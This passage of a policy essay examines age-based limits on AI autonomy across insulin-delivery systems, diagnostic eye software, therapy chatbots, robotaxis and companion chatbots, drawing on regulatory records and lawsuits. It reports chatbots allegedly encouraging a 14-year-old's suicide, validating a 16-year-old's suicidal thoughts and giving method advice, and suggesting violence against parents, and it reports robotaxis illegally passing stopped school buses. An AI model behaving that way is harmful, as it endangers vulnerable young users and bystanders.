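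The FDA left out two groups of children for different reasons. It called that version of the device unsafe for children aged six and under. For those aged 7 to 13, it noted only that Medtronic was still running studies, so the data needed to include them were not yet available.

The data on the older group led to FDA approval on 21 June 2018, the day Medtronic (2018) announced it. In that group, 105 children aged 7 to 11 wore the device for about three and a half months without any serious adverse events associated with it. The approval extended to age 13, so the agency evidently accepted that 12- and 13-year-olds, who fall between two tested groups, didn't need a trial of their own.

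On 31 August 2020 the agency approved a successor, the 770G, for children aged two to six, according to Open Minds' *FDA Approves Automated Insulin Delivery & Monitoring System For Children With Diabetes*. American Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA Approves Automated Insulin Delivery, Monitoring System for Young Pediatric Patients* reports that the 770G was still not approved for anyone who needed less than eight units of insulin a day.

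That minimum dose applies at any age. An extra half-unit is 1% of the daily insulin for someone who takes 50 units a day, but more than 6% for someone who takes eight. The FDA lowered the age limit but kept the minimum dose, which suggests that part of the danger the age limit was meant to prevent came from low insulin needs.

Tandem Diabetes Care's Control-IQ system allows a better comparison because researchers ran a randomised trial in each age group. The main measure was time in range, the share of the day with glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre. *New closed-loop insulin systems* gives the results for people aged 14 and over, and *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* gives those for the youngest children. In the table, the comparison groups used a glucose sensor with an ordinary pump or, for some of the youngest children, with injections.

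| Age group | US availability | Trial | Time in range with Control-IQ | Time in range in the comparison group | Severe lows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 and over | Cleared December 2019 | 168 people, 6 months | 61% to 71% | 59% to 59% | None |
| 6 to 13 | Cleared June 2020 | 101 children, 16 weeks | 53% to 67% | 51% to 55% | None |
| 2 to 5 | Launched March 2025 | 102 children, 13 weeks | 56.7% to 69.3% | 54.9% to 55.9% | Two with Control-IQ, one without |

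The benefit was nearly the same at every age. *Real-World Use of Control-IQ Technology* reports an adjusted gain of 11 percentage points for both older groups and 12 for preschoolers, or close to three more hours in range each day. But the levels reached differed, with adults averaging more than 70% of the day in range during a year of ordinary use and children more than 60%.

Only the youngest group had any severe lows, which seems to support an age limit. Very young children may have more of them, but that group's trial gives no sign that the automation is the cause. *Improvement in Glucometric Outcomes After Control-IQ Initiation* reports two severe lows among the 68 children in the Control-IQ group and one among the 34 in the standard-care group, so the rate was identical. Three events are far too few to be confident either way.

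The trials also don't show that the product teenagers wore in 2019 would have been safe for a toddler. *Safety and Performance of the Tandem t:slim X2 with Control-IQ*, a pilot study in children aged two to five, used a modified version of the commercial system, so the device changed along with the permission to use it. Because these are the systems that succeeded, their good results in small children can't show that the earlier limits were unnecessary.

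Clearance for use in pregnancy took even longer. Doctors aim for a tighter glucose range during pregnancy, 63 to 140 mg/dL, so results based on the usual range did not directly apply. The trial behind the 2026 US clearance had 88 participants (Contemporary OB/GYN, 2026). Participants using the system spent 12.6 percentage points more of their time in the tighter range (HCPLive, 2026), a gain similar to the one in children.

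European patients had been able to use a different system authorised for pregnancy, CamAPS FX, since March 2020, according to Close Concerns' *Tandem’s Control-IQ+ receives CE-Mark for T2D as well as T1D during pregnancy*. Pregnancy is equally dangerous on both sides of the Atlantic, so the six-year gap depended on which companies had tested their products and where they had applied. Close Concerns also describes pregnancy trials as difficult to design and fund. An indication therefore reflects commercial decisions as well as the patient's risk, and a patient outside it may not be in unusual danger.

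### An eye exam without a doctor

Diabetes can damage the retina before a person notices any change in sight. IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in April 2018, checks photographs of the retina for this damage and, without a clinician interpreting them, either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in a year. The clinic may have nobody qualified to check this one decision, whereas the user of an insulin pump can correct the hundreds of small decisions the pump makes each day.

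The original indication covered adults aged 22 and over. The main trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes aged 22 or older at ten primary care sites, so it produced no evidence about children. The FDA advised against using the system in pregnancy because retinal damage can progress very quickly during pregnancy, and the software was not intended to assess rapidly progressing disease. The company later renamed the product LumineticsCore and kept the minimum age of 22 in its labelling.

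In the trial, the software correctly identified 87.4% of the people who had more than mild disease and 89.5% of those who didn't. Even if it were as accurate in children, a positive result would be less likely to be correct, because fewer children have the disease. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 adults tested have it, but only 30 of every 1,000 children. The software would refer about 259 adults, of whom 175 (about two in three) would have the disease. It would refer about 128 children, of whom 26 (about one in five) would have it.

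So the same software with the same accuracy can perform differently in two groups. Whether that justifies an age limit depends on how much harm a mistake does. A false alarm sends a child to a specialist unnecessarily, which is inconvenient but rarely serious, while a missed case can lead to the child losing some sight.

Keeping the software from young people also carries a risk, because many may then go without an eye exam. In ACCESS, a randomised trial published in 2024, researchers offered the AI exam to patients aged 8 to 21 during a diabetes appointment. All of them completed an eye exam within six months, compared with 22% of the patients the clinic referred to an eye specialist in the usual way. The trial had 164 participants and measured completed exams rather than saved sight, but an exam can only detect disease in patients who complete it.

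### Generative AI therapists

The FDA has not authorised a generative AI device for mental health for patients of any age. Moen (2026), in *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, a page on a wellness company's website, counted 1,614 authorisations on the agency's list of AI-enabled devices in September 2026, and none was for such a device. The FDA has authorised narrower digital treatments that don't hold conversations, including one for certain symptoms of schizophrenia that it cleared in July 2026.

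On 6 November 2025 the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, about age. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes the hypothetical product the panel discussed, a prescription chatbot therapist for people aged 22 and over with major depression who were not in therapy. The FDA asked how the risks would change if the maker sold it without a prescription, if it also diagnosed depression without a clinician, and if it diagnosed and treated several conditions. Finally, the FDA asked about the prescription version for people aged 21 and under.

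These questions varied the system's autonomy and the patient's age separately, and the committee thought both mattered. According to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), members considered every non-prescription version significantly riskier than the original, and the version that handled several conditions on its own the riskiest. They considered even the prescribed version substantially riskier for children and adolescents than for adults, citing developing brains, differences in maturity and the role of caregivers. They asked for large trials in young people and continuous oversight by clinicians, and expressed "strong discomfort" with any non-prescription or autonomous use.

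The committee did not conclude that young people should be denied such a device. Members thought it could give coping tools to a teenager who couldn't see a therapist because of stigma or her parents' resistance, but they also worried that poorer children would get the chatbot while others saw a clinician. In the public session, Michael Abrams of the advocacy group Public Citizen argued that children and adolescents should not use autonomous therapy tools until trials had shown the tools to be safe and effective in adults.

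Another speaker, Nicholas Jacobson, whose team at Dartmouth built the therapy chatbot Therabot, questioned whether an indication suits this kind of product. He warned against rigid rules tied to a single diagnosis, because patients often have several conditions at once. An insulin system can be designed around a certain type of diabetes alone, but people with anxiety or an eating disorder will also use a therapy chatbot for depression, whatever its label allows.

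The committee based its advice on expert judgement, without separate trials for different age groups like those done for insulin systems. Its members may well be right that a chatbot therapist is more dangerous for a 15-year-old, but they can only guess how much more dangerous.

On 18 August 2026 the FDA (2026) followed with a discussion paper on generative AI in all kinds of medical device. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the paper would rank risk on two scales. The first runs from software that only informs to software that acts by itself, and the second measures the consequences of relying on a wrong output. The patient group has no separate scale, but it could affect the second one, since the same wrong output may do more harm to a child than to an adult. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public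 Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that functions aimed at patients may need tighter controls because people without medical training find it harder to recognise errors.

The paper also raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards, as Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes. That could bring a device to neglected groups sooner, but the maker would also be discovering the device's faults on them. Yesil Science's brief report *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026) suggests that the government has already begun to let some medical AI reach patients before its safety is proven.

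The discussion paper changes no rules. The FDA took comments until 19 October and received hundreds (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). For now, the FDA's position differs from Illinois's, which forbids unsupervised AI therapy at every age. A company could in principle win FDA authorisation for adults first, then return with evidence about teenagers.

### The cost of exclusion

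People left out of trials still fall ill. In the 1950s doctors gave newborns the antibiotic chloramphenicol at doses they thought safe, and some of the babies died because their immature livers couldn't clear it. In the 1960s the paediatrician Harry Shirkey called children "therapeutic orphans", because manufacturers sold many drugs without testing them in children and doctors had to prescribe them anyway.

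Thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, made regulators cautious about including women in drug trials. In 1977 the FDA advised companies to keep women who could become pregnant out of early trials, and it withdrew that advice only in 1993. The advice protected fetuses from experimental drugs, but it also meant that women later took many of those drugs, sometimes while pregnant, with little evidence about the right dose or the risks.

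The gap in evidence was still large decades later. Adam, Polifka and Friedman reported in 2011 that the risk of birth defects was undetermined for almost 98% of 172 drugs that the FDA had approved between 2000 and 2010. For 73%, there were no human data.

Children face a similar problem. Shah and colleagues reported in 2007 that 79% of children in a large sample of US hospital stays had received at least one drug off-label, meaning outside its authorised use. Sutherell and colleagues (2010) studied children treated by heart specialists with devices such as stents, and found off-label use in 63% of them. Off-label use may be the best treatment available for a child with a rare heart defect. But each doctor has to work out the risks from experience and scattered reports, and perhaps nobody is collecting the results.

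A ban meant to keep a child from using an untested product can therefore leave her using it anyway, still without testing. Whether this happens depends on how badly she needs the product. Parents of a diabetic four-year-old have a strong reason to get around an age limit on insulin pumps, but few would go to much trouble to get her a companion chatbot. A lonely 15-year-old might go to that trouble herself, and she can probably get one without her parents' help.

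### Whom the label binds

US law lets a doctor who has a genuine treatment relationship with a patient prescribe a lawfully marketed device for a condition or age group that its label doesn't cover. But the manufacturer may not promote the device for that use. The label therefore restricts the manufacturer much more than the doctor, although insurers may refuse to pay for off-label treatment, and a doctor may have to defend the decision in court if the patient is harmed.

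Patients are sometimes willing to use more automation than their doctors can offer. Before the first commercial automated insulin system reached the market, some people with diabetes had built their own by connecting a glucose sensor and an insulin pump with software that volunteers shared online. Parents did the same for their children.

A long dispute over electric shock devices shows how strongly the law used to protect clinicians. In 2020 the FDA banned devices that shock people to stop them from injuring themselves or attacking others. One centre in Massachusetts was using them on people with developmental disabilities. A federal appeals court struck down the ban in 2021 because the agency had no power to forbid one use of a device that remained lawful for other uses. Congress gave the FDA that power in December 2022. For nearly all devices, though, the FDA still relies on the clinician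 to decide whether an exception makes sense.

This discretion answers one of the main objections to sorting people by group. If a small 13-year-old needs an insulin system authorised only from age 14, her doctor can prescribe it, and the age limit serves as a strong warning. The arrangement works because the decision to give her the system rests with a qualified person who knows her age and diagnosis and can lose their licence for being reckless.

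### From insulin pumps to consumer AI

Device law supports restricting AI autonomy according to who is affected, provided the restriction is lifted for one group at a time as evidence arrives. The minimum age for Medtronic's systems fell from 14 to two in just under four years, and Control-IQ's did the same in a little over five. The record gives much weaker support to permanent exclusion, since the later trials found that small children gained about as much as teenagers.

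Consumer chatbots lack several conditions that made this possible. A glucose sensor takes a reading every few minutes, and specialists agree on what a good reading is, but no sensor measures whether a 13-year-old depends too much on a companion chatbot. Companies also replace the models behind their chatbots so often that a five-year sequence of trials would produce evidence about a product no longer in use.

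The incentives also differ. A company must study toddlers before it can sell insulin pumps for them. A companion app sold for entertainment makes no medical claim, so its maker can usually sign up teenagers without studying them first. At the November 2025 meeting, Sneha Dave of the patient group Generation Patient asked the FDA to close this gap by regulating AI companions as medical devices. If it did, the agency would have to decide what condition they treat. Loneliness is an obvious candidate, but many people use companions for fun.

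It is also clearer in medicine what people would do without the product. Without an automated system, a diabetic child's parents must work out her doses themselves, including at night, so researchers can compare the system with what the parents do. A child without a companion chatbot might phone a friend, read, or lie awake miserable, and a restriction could help or hurt her depending on which she would do.

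Better trials could settle much of the question for insulin systems. They would have to test the same version of a device in several age groups and count serious harms as well as hours in the target blood sugar range. If severe low blood sugar occurs at a rate of 5 episodes per 100 patient-years in one group and 10 in another, a study needs roughly 470 patient-years in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The 68 young children in the Control-IQ trial contributed 17 patient-years. Registries of off-label users could supply some of the remaining evidence, but doctors choose those patients, who may be unusually ill or have unusually careful parents.

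For chatbots, researchers would first have to agree on which outcomes to measure, such as sleep, school attendance, time with friends and self-harm. A trial would need to follow these for months in adults and teenagers who use the same version. Repeating the trial with the next two or three major versions would show whether the difference between the age groups was shrinking, which would help decide between an age limit and a single standard for everyone.

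## Are children safer without driverless vehicles?

Researchers tested insulin pumps separately in teenagers, schoolchildren and toddlers. Nobody has run similar tests for children who ride alone in driverless cars. Regulators have mostly forbidden such rides and put off the question of whether they are safe. Whether these bans make children safer depends partly on how the children travel instead.

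### The Transdev school shuttle

In autumn 2018, the transport company Transdev used a driverless shuttle to take children to school in Babcock Ranch, a planned community near Fort Myers, Florida. According to the company's statement, reproduced in School Transportation News' *NHTSA Orders Autonomous School Shuttle to Stop Operating*, the shuttle ran only on Fridays and carried at most five pupils, always the same ones, for three blocks on private roads. It went no faster than 8 miles per hour, an employee rode along as a safety monitor, and the families had given permission. After about five weeks, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, ordered Transdev to stop.

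NHTSA justified the order partly by saying that school buses have to meet rigorous federal standards because they transport children, "a vulnerable population".

But Transdev had also gone beyond its permit. The shuttle did not meet federal vehicle standards, and in March 2018 NHTSA had let the company import it temporarily for one demonstration project. Transdev never told the agency that it planned to carry children to school. NHTSA warned that it could seek a fine, cancel the import permission or make the company export the shuttle. An undisclosed use with adult passengers might have brought the same warning, so the order is weak evidence that NHTSA thought the shuttle too dangerous for children.

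The rule depended on both the passengers and the purpose of the trip. Schlosser reported in *NHTSA Directs Operator of Driverless Shuttle to Stop Transporting Children* (2018) that NHTSA's letter quoted the federal definition of a school bus, a bus likely to be used significantly to take pupils to or from school or related events. Transdev replied that it did not call the shuttle a school bus and that the local school had no part in the project, although photographs showed a yellow vehicle with the word "school" on the front. Children could ride the same shuttle with their parents at weekends, as they had since November 2017, but the same trip on a Friday was unlawful.

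On the other four school days, the pupils walked or cycled. NHTSA's announcement did not compare the shuttle with walking, and the difference in risk over three quiet blocks was probably tiny. But even a slow shuttle can hurt someone. In February 2020, NHTSA suspended passenger service on the same make of shuttle after one in Columbus, Ohio, stopped suddenly at about 7 miles per hour and threw a passenger from a seat.

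The order did enforce a sensible duty to disclose who would be riding. NHTSA said that if it had known children would ride, it would have considered whether the shuttle met school bus rules and whether the children needed extra protection. It might then have approved the project with conditions.

### California's ban on minors riding alone

Two California agencies regulate robotaxis. The DMV decides whether a driverless car may use public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) licenses the companies that carry passengers. The CPUC's *Decision Authorizing Deployment of Drivered and Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service* (Decision 20-11-046, 2020) allowed companies to charge for driverless rides but kept an existing ban on carrying unaccompanied minors.

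In its decision, the commission gave no reason for continuing the ban and said only that it might return to it later. It had asked companies, cities and advocacy groups whether it should allow such rides, and most ignored the question. Waymo and its competitor Zoox wanted to postpone the matter. San Francisco's airport did not oppose new rules for carrying minors, but wanted them to include advanced protections for vulnerable passengers. The commission left the ban in place without finding that driverless cars were more dangerous for a 15-year-old than for an adult.

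In the same decision, the commission rejected a proposal to single out vulnerable passengers in its safety goal. Several public agencies had suggested a goal of protecting all passengers, "especially vulnerable passengers". The commission adopted the goal without those words, saying that it protects all customers "without preference or exception". It accepted that some groups need procedures suited to them, and California kept a rule that excludes one vulnerable group.

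A company that wants to offer driverless rides must submit a passenger safety plan. The plan must explain how passengers will identify the right car, get in and out safely, and contact a person during the ride. It must also explain how the company will respond to dangers such as a hostile stranger. These measures must work for disabled passengers too. Other parties can comment on the plan, and the company must submit a new version before making any change that materially affects its approach to passenger safety.

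The DMV judges the driving, so the commission is concerned with everything else that can happen to a passenger. A better crash record is relevant to whether children should ride alone, but it doesn't show whether they would be safe from those other risks.

California once had a similar default for ordinary ride-hailing. SEIU's *Appendix to Complaint* (2026) reproduces plans that Uber and Lyft filed in 2016, when both companies barred unaccompanied minors and enforced the ban largely through their terms of service and reports from drivers. Uber opposed making drivers check every passenger's identity, arguing that this would expose names, addresses and dates of birth. It also cited an estimate that as many as 11% of US citizens had no government-issued photo identification.

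Uber also described a case in which breaking the rule might be safer than following it. A driver arrives late at night in a neighbourhood that worries him and finds that the passenger seems to be a child, alone. Uber thought the driver might reasonably complete the trip and report it afterwards. With a driverless car, the company has to make that decision remotely or write a rule for it in advance.

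### Parents who order the ride

A minimum age for account holders doesn't control who gets into the car. A draft of CPUC's *Order Instituting Rulemaking to Establish Polices, Processes, and Rules* cited news reports that some parents were putting their children in driverless cars alone, which broke both the state's rule and the companies' terms. The order opened the commission's current review of robotaxi rules on 28 August 2025, with unaccompanied minors among the subjects (CPUC, 2025).

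In March 2026 the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) filed a complaint accusing Waymo of allowing unaccompanied minors in its cars, according to Daily Journal's *Complaint alleges Waymo illegally transported minors in driverless vehicles* (2026). SEIU has an interest in the outcome because it is affiliated with a union of ride-hailing drivers who compete with Waymo. But the claim that children were riding alone was plausible, since the commission had already acknowledged reports of it.

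Waymo was also asking the commission to approve a new passenger safety plan, which it needed to expand in northern and southern California and to use a new vehicle. On 1 May the commission's staff asked for more information about how the company keeps minors from riding alone. According to CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), Waymo answered on 15 May that account holders in California must be at least 18, that it tries to detect minors inside the car and intervene, that it enforces its terms of service against customers who break them, and that it has a procedure for when it identifies a child travelling alone.

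The staff approved the plan on 14 August. They found Waymo's answer "responsive" to their request, which means that the company had supplied the information, not that its checks catch most children. The approval letter doesn't give a detection rate or show how often Waymo mistakes a small adult for a teenager, as any check based on appearance sometimes will.

Pearl (2026), in *LA's Waymo Stunt-Riding Teens Get Account Suspended*, described young people who climbed partly out of the windows of a moving Waymo in Santa Monica that June. A witness thought the youngest was eight or nine. Waymo suspended the account only after the ride. A human driver would probably have pulled over and told them to sit down.

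Waymo would prefer to carry teenagers openly. In a January filing, Waymo (2026) asked the commission to lift the ban and to decide first on riders aged 14 to 17. The company had wanted to wait in 2020, but it now argued that the risks were generally similar to those of ride-hailing and public transport. It also wanted each operator to choose its own minimum age.

CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposed decision dated 4 September, dealt with permits and administration and left unaccompanied minors to a later ruling. Commissioners could vote on it on 8 October at the earliest. No ruling on minors appears to have followed by early December.

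### Fourteen in Phoenix, thirteen in a model law

In the Phoenix area, Waymo lets people aged 14 to 17 ride alone through accounts linked to a parent's. It doesn't allow this in San Francisco, although it uses the same basic technology there. Safe Kids Worldwide, a charity that works to prevent childhood injuries, has published a model law that sets the age threshold for riding alone at 13.

These ages make more sense as judgements about what a passenger has to do than about how well the car drives. Someone riding alone must find the right vehicle, fasten a seat belt, ask for help when something goes wrong and decide whether to get out if the car stops in a strange place. Many 13-year-olds can do all this, but few six-year-olds can. A six-year-old also needs a booster seat, and no adult is in the car to notice if she has slipped out of the belt.

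California's minimum age of 18 fits a different concern, that only an adult can accept the company's terms and take responsibility for the account. But a parent can do both for a 16-year-old, as parents do in Phoenix.

### How the child would travel otherwise

Waymo calculates that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, as Fortune reported that November. This is the best evidence that robotaxis could make children safer.

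But the calculation counts crashes in which anybody was hurt, including people in other vehicles, so it doesn't show how much safer a particular passenger is, such as a child riding alone. A child and an adult in the same car face the same chance of a crash, but the child may be more badly hurt if nobody made her wear a seat belt. The calculation also compares driverless vehicles with a broad population of human drivers, and few children have an average driver as their only alternative.

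In *The Relative Risks of School Travel* (2002), a US National Research Council committee estimated that about 800 school-age children died each year in road crashes during normal school travel hours. Only about 2% of these deaths involved school buses, even counting children outside the bus. More than half were in crashes of vehicles driven by teenagers. The figures are old, but they show how much children's safety without driverless vehicles depends on how they travel instead.

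The next table sets an average human driver's risk per mile at 100. The robotaxi's risk of 18 comes from applying Waymo's 82% reduction as if it held for the passenger, and the other numbers are invented.

| How the teenager travels | Risk per mile |
|---|---|
| School bus | 5 |
| Robotaxi | 18 |
| Car driven by a careful parent | 50 |
| Car driven by an average driver | 100 |
| Car driven by a teenage friend | 300 |

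Suppose 100 teenagers switch to robotaxis for trips of the same length. If 40 of them used to take the school bus, 40 rode with a careful parent and 20 rode with a friend, their average risk falls from 82 to 18. If instead 90 used to take the bus and 10 rode with a parent, their average risk rises from 9.5 to 18. The robotaxis are equally safe in both cases, so the difference comes from how the teenagers used to travel.

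Some of the new rides would also be trips that wouldn't otherwise happen. A 16-year-old who would have stayed at home takes on a small added risk, but she may get to a job or see a friend. And each ride affects other road users. A robotaxi often drives some distance empty to reach its next passenger, although a parent who drops a child at school usually drives home alone too.

Rules for human drivers can also remove alternatives. Uber ended its teen rides in California after the state began to require fingerprint checks for drivers who carry unaccompanied minors. The checks are meant to keep people with certain criminal records from being alone in a car with a child. Some companies that specialise in carrying children, such as HopSkipDrive, already fingerprinted their drivers, so it was still possible to run such a service. But the requirement may have left some teenagers to choose between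 being driven by a friend and having no ride.

A driverless car has no driver who could assault the passenger, which is the danger the fingerprint checks address. Waymo made a related point about rides shared by strangers, saying that a driver's presence can bring its own risks. A child may still deal with the company's staff, such as a support worker speaking through the car or someone sent to recover it. The commission has asked whether those employees should have background checks too. Waymo said operators should follow the ride-hailing requirements for minors, except those specific to drivers.

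### Stranded, or at the wrong door

A child can come to harm in a robotaxi even without a crash. The car might stop partway through the trip, let her out on the wrong side of a busy road or arrive at a house where nobody is home. She might fall ill, or a stranger might stand in front of the car and refuse to move. Adults face most of these problems too, but usually have more ways to deal with them.

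San Francisco's power cut of 20 December 2025 gives some idea of what passengers might experience in a large failure. Traffic lights went dark across nearly a third of the city. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but some sent requests to remote workers to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and a backlog formed. In its January filing, Waymo counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. In more than 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the vehicle in the rest, up to about 60 cases. Waymo cautioned that ordinary traffic and other causes accounted for some of the stops.

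Waymo tells passengers in a stopped car to stay seated and belted, but says they can use their own judgement about leaving. That is reasonable advice for an adult, but a ten-year-old in a dark intersection may not know whether it is safer to stay or get out, and a parent on the phone may not know either. Waymo says that its support staff contact riders when the software detects an interrupted trip, and the plan approved in August adds a way for them to send a replacement car. Both would help, but the child would still have to wait for someone to answer or for another car to get through.

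Some conveniences for adults might need different settings for children. The August plan lets passengers change where they are picked up or dropped off during a trip. A parent might want to lock the destination or allow changes only between home and school. This would limit the passenger's choices more than the car's autonomy, and an older teenager might well object.

These problems probably happen more often than crashes, but most of them do less harm. Suppose a teenager's average trip is 5 miles, a robotaxi has one injury crash per million miles, and one trip in 2,000 leaves the passenger stranded. There would then be one injury crash every 200,000 trips, and 100 strandings for each injury crash. If one stranding in 100 hurt the passenger, strandings would cause as many injuries as crashes. The chance may be well below that for a 16-year-old with a charged phone, but it could easily be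 higher for a six-year-old. In that case, most of the danger would be missing from the crash record.

This is a stronger argument for a minimum age than one based on crash figures. The right age probably also depends on how often the cars fail to finish a trip and how quickly a person can reach them, and companies can improve both.

### Children outside the car

Rules about accounts don't protect children crossing the road. The clearest known problem with driverless vehicles for these children has involved school buses. When a US school bus stops to let pupils on or off, it flashes red lights and extends a stop sign from its side, and other drivers must generally stop.

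In November 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, told Waymo that its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses 19 times since the start of the school year. In one case a pupil had only just crossed in front of the car. Some of the incidents happened after Waymo had changed its software to prevent them. The district asked Waymo to stop operating its cars while pupils were travelling to and from school until it had fixed the problem, but the company refused.

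In December Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles by updating their software. The district reported further incidents afterward, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, opened its own inquiry. According to its preliminary account of one January incident, a Waymo car sent a remote worker a query about whether a school bus had its signals on. Human involvement was supposed to make the car safer in such situations, but here the worker made things worse by wrongly answering no, and the car went past the bus.

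An association of state school-transport directors estimated that human drivers also passed stopped school buses more than 43 million times in the 2022–23 school year. Waymo's total for Austin is tiny by comparison, but so was its fleet, and a fair comparison would need the number of times each kind of driver met a stopped bus. The district also said that about 98% of human drivers who got one ticket for passing a bus never got a second, while Waymo's cars kept repeating the mistake. A software fix should be far better than a ticket because it can correct every car at once, but every car has the same fault until the fix works.

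A collision in Santa Monica is harder to judge. On 23 January 2026, during morning drop-off near an elementary school, a child ran into the road from behind a double-parked vehicle and a Waymo hit her, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that its car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. If so, the car's faster reaction reduced its energy at impact by more than four-fifths.

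Waymo's comparison seems to assume that a human driver would have been going the same speed as its car when the child appeared. A driver who saw a school, a crossing guard and a row of double-parked cars might have slowed to 10 mph. The Santa Monica collision may therefore show both that the software brakes better than people do and that it should have been driving more slowly. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car was operating cautiously enough given how close it was to the school.

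The Austin request would have dealt with both dangers by removing the cars at the relevant times, but it would also have taken robotaxis away from everyone else who wanted one at those hours. Some of those passengers would have used human drivers, and if Waymo's overall figures apply in Austin, that would have led to more injury crashes elsewhere in the city. A narrower limit would avoid much of the lost service and added risk. Waymo could keep its cars off streets where buses are stopping, or cap their speed near schools at the start and end of the school day.

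A state agency with the power to restrict where or when a company drives can impose a limit of this kind, as California did with freeways in November (Kelety, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026), but a school district can only request one.

### The evidence that is missing

Phoenix is the obvious place to study this, because teenagers there already ride alone legally. Waymo could publish how many trips they take, how often a trip ends early or in the wrong place, how long a person takes to respond and how often anyone is hurt. Independent researchers could ask the teenagers how they would have travelled otherwise, and compare them with similar teenagers in cities without the service. Parents who sign up may be unusually careful or busy, so simply comparing their families with those who don't use the service could mislead.

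Settling the question with crash data alone would take a long time. If robotaxis have one injury crash per million miles and the drivers they replace have two, a study would need roughly 24 million miles in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 5 miles a trip, that is almost 5 million rides by teenagers. Data on strandings would give an answer much sooner. If strandings happen once in 2,000 trips, 100,000 rides would produce about 50, enough to learn what usually happens next and whether 14-year-olds cope worse than 17-year-olds.

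California could collect this evidence by opening the service first to 16- and 17-year-olds who have a parent's permission. It could then lower the age if few of them were harmed. In its draft order, the commission already asked how companies should report rides by unaccompanied minors, including any incidents. Under the present ban, the rides that parents arrange on their own accounts produce little usable data because families have a reason to hide them.

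For children on the street, the most useful figures would be robotaxis' speed near schools and the share of stopped school buses they pass illegally, compared with those for human drivers on the same roads. Cameras on the buses and the cars already record much of this. Injuries to children are rare enough that a city could wait years to see a clear difference, but it could find out within one school term whether the cars were stopping for school buses.

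## Should AI companions exclude children or change for them?

California could keep minors from riding alone in robotaxis before many of them had tried it, but it is too late to do that with companion chatbots. Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that advises families on technology, found in a 2025 survey that 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month. Gioino (2026) reports in *As New York’s mom Governor, I’m taking action* that the governor's office cited these figures when New York enacted its latest chatbot law.

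A legislature can now bar minors from using AI companions or make companies redesign the products. Redesign is the better choice if the harm comes from features a company can switch off, but the case for exclusion is stronger if young people are harmed whatever the features are.

### Deaths and lawsuits

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after forming a romantic and sexual attachment to a Character.AI chatbot modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. The California Legislature's *Governor's Veto* (2025), an analysis of a failed chatbot bill, reproduces some of the conversations. When he wrote about suicide, the chatbot told him not to talk like that, but added that it would die if it lost him. On the night of his death, he asked what would happen if he came home to it right then, and the chatbot urged him to come.

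Sewell's mother sued in October 2024, and a federal judge let most of the case go ahead the following May. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle on undisclosed terms, according to ABA Journal's *Just like a bad suitor, AI personalities can be dangerous*. They also settled several other suits over minors that month, according to the New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee*. Because of the settlement, no court decided whether the chatbot caused Sewell's death.

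Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversation with ChatGPT, which he had first used for schoolwork. His parents allege in a lawsuit that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from turning to his family and advised him on methods. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. In October 2026, Gioino still described the family's claims as allegations.

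A Texas family's suit concerns a 17-year-old boy with autism who withdrew from his parents and lost about 20 pounds. When he complained that they were limiting his screen time, a chatbot allegedly replied that it was sometimes not surprised to read about children killing their parents after years of abuse.

These cases show how a chatbot could plausibly harm a child, but not how often it happens. Suppose ten million American teenagers use companions regularly. About seven in every 100,000 people their age die by suicide each year, so about 700 of these users would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect. If chatbots raised or lowered the risk by a tenth, there would be 70 more or 70 fewer deaths a year. A handful of lawsuits is compatible with either, and deaths that chatbots help prevent don't lead to lawsuits.

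The lawsuits also don't establish that the danger is limited to children. Families and users filed seven suits against OpenAI in November 2025 over suicides and delusions, and six of them concerned adults. The legislature's analysis describes a woman with schizophrenia who stopped taking her medication after ChatGPT reportedly told her that she didn't have the condition.

### What teenagers report

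Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a fact sheet supporting the New York bill, reports that about a third of teenagers in the organisation's survey found conversations with AI companions as satisfying as those with real friends, and that a third had felt uncomfortable with something a chatbot did. The fact sheet leaves out some of the more reassuring answers from the same survey, which covered 1,060 people aged 13 to 17. Four in five users spent more time with real friends than with companions, and 39% said they had used social skills in real life that they had practised on a chatbot.

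McBain and colleagues reported in 2025 that 13% of 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked generative AI for mental health advice. Of those, 93% said it had helped. That is encouraging, but people often like advice that does them no good, and a teenager may call the advice helpful while still upset enough to keep asking for it.

Surveys like these question people only once. If lonely teenagers use AI companions more, the companions may have made them lonely, or the teenagers may have started using them because they were already lonely.

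### Experiments, mostly on adults

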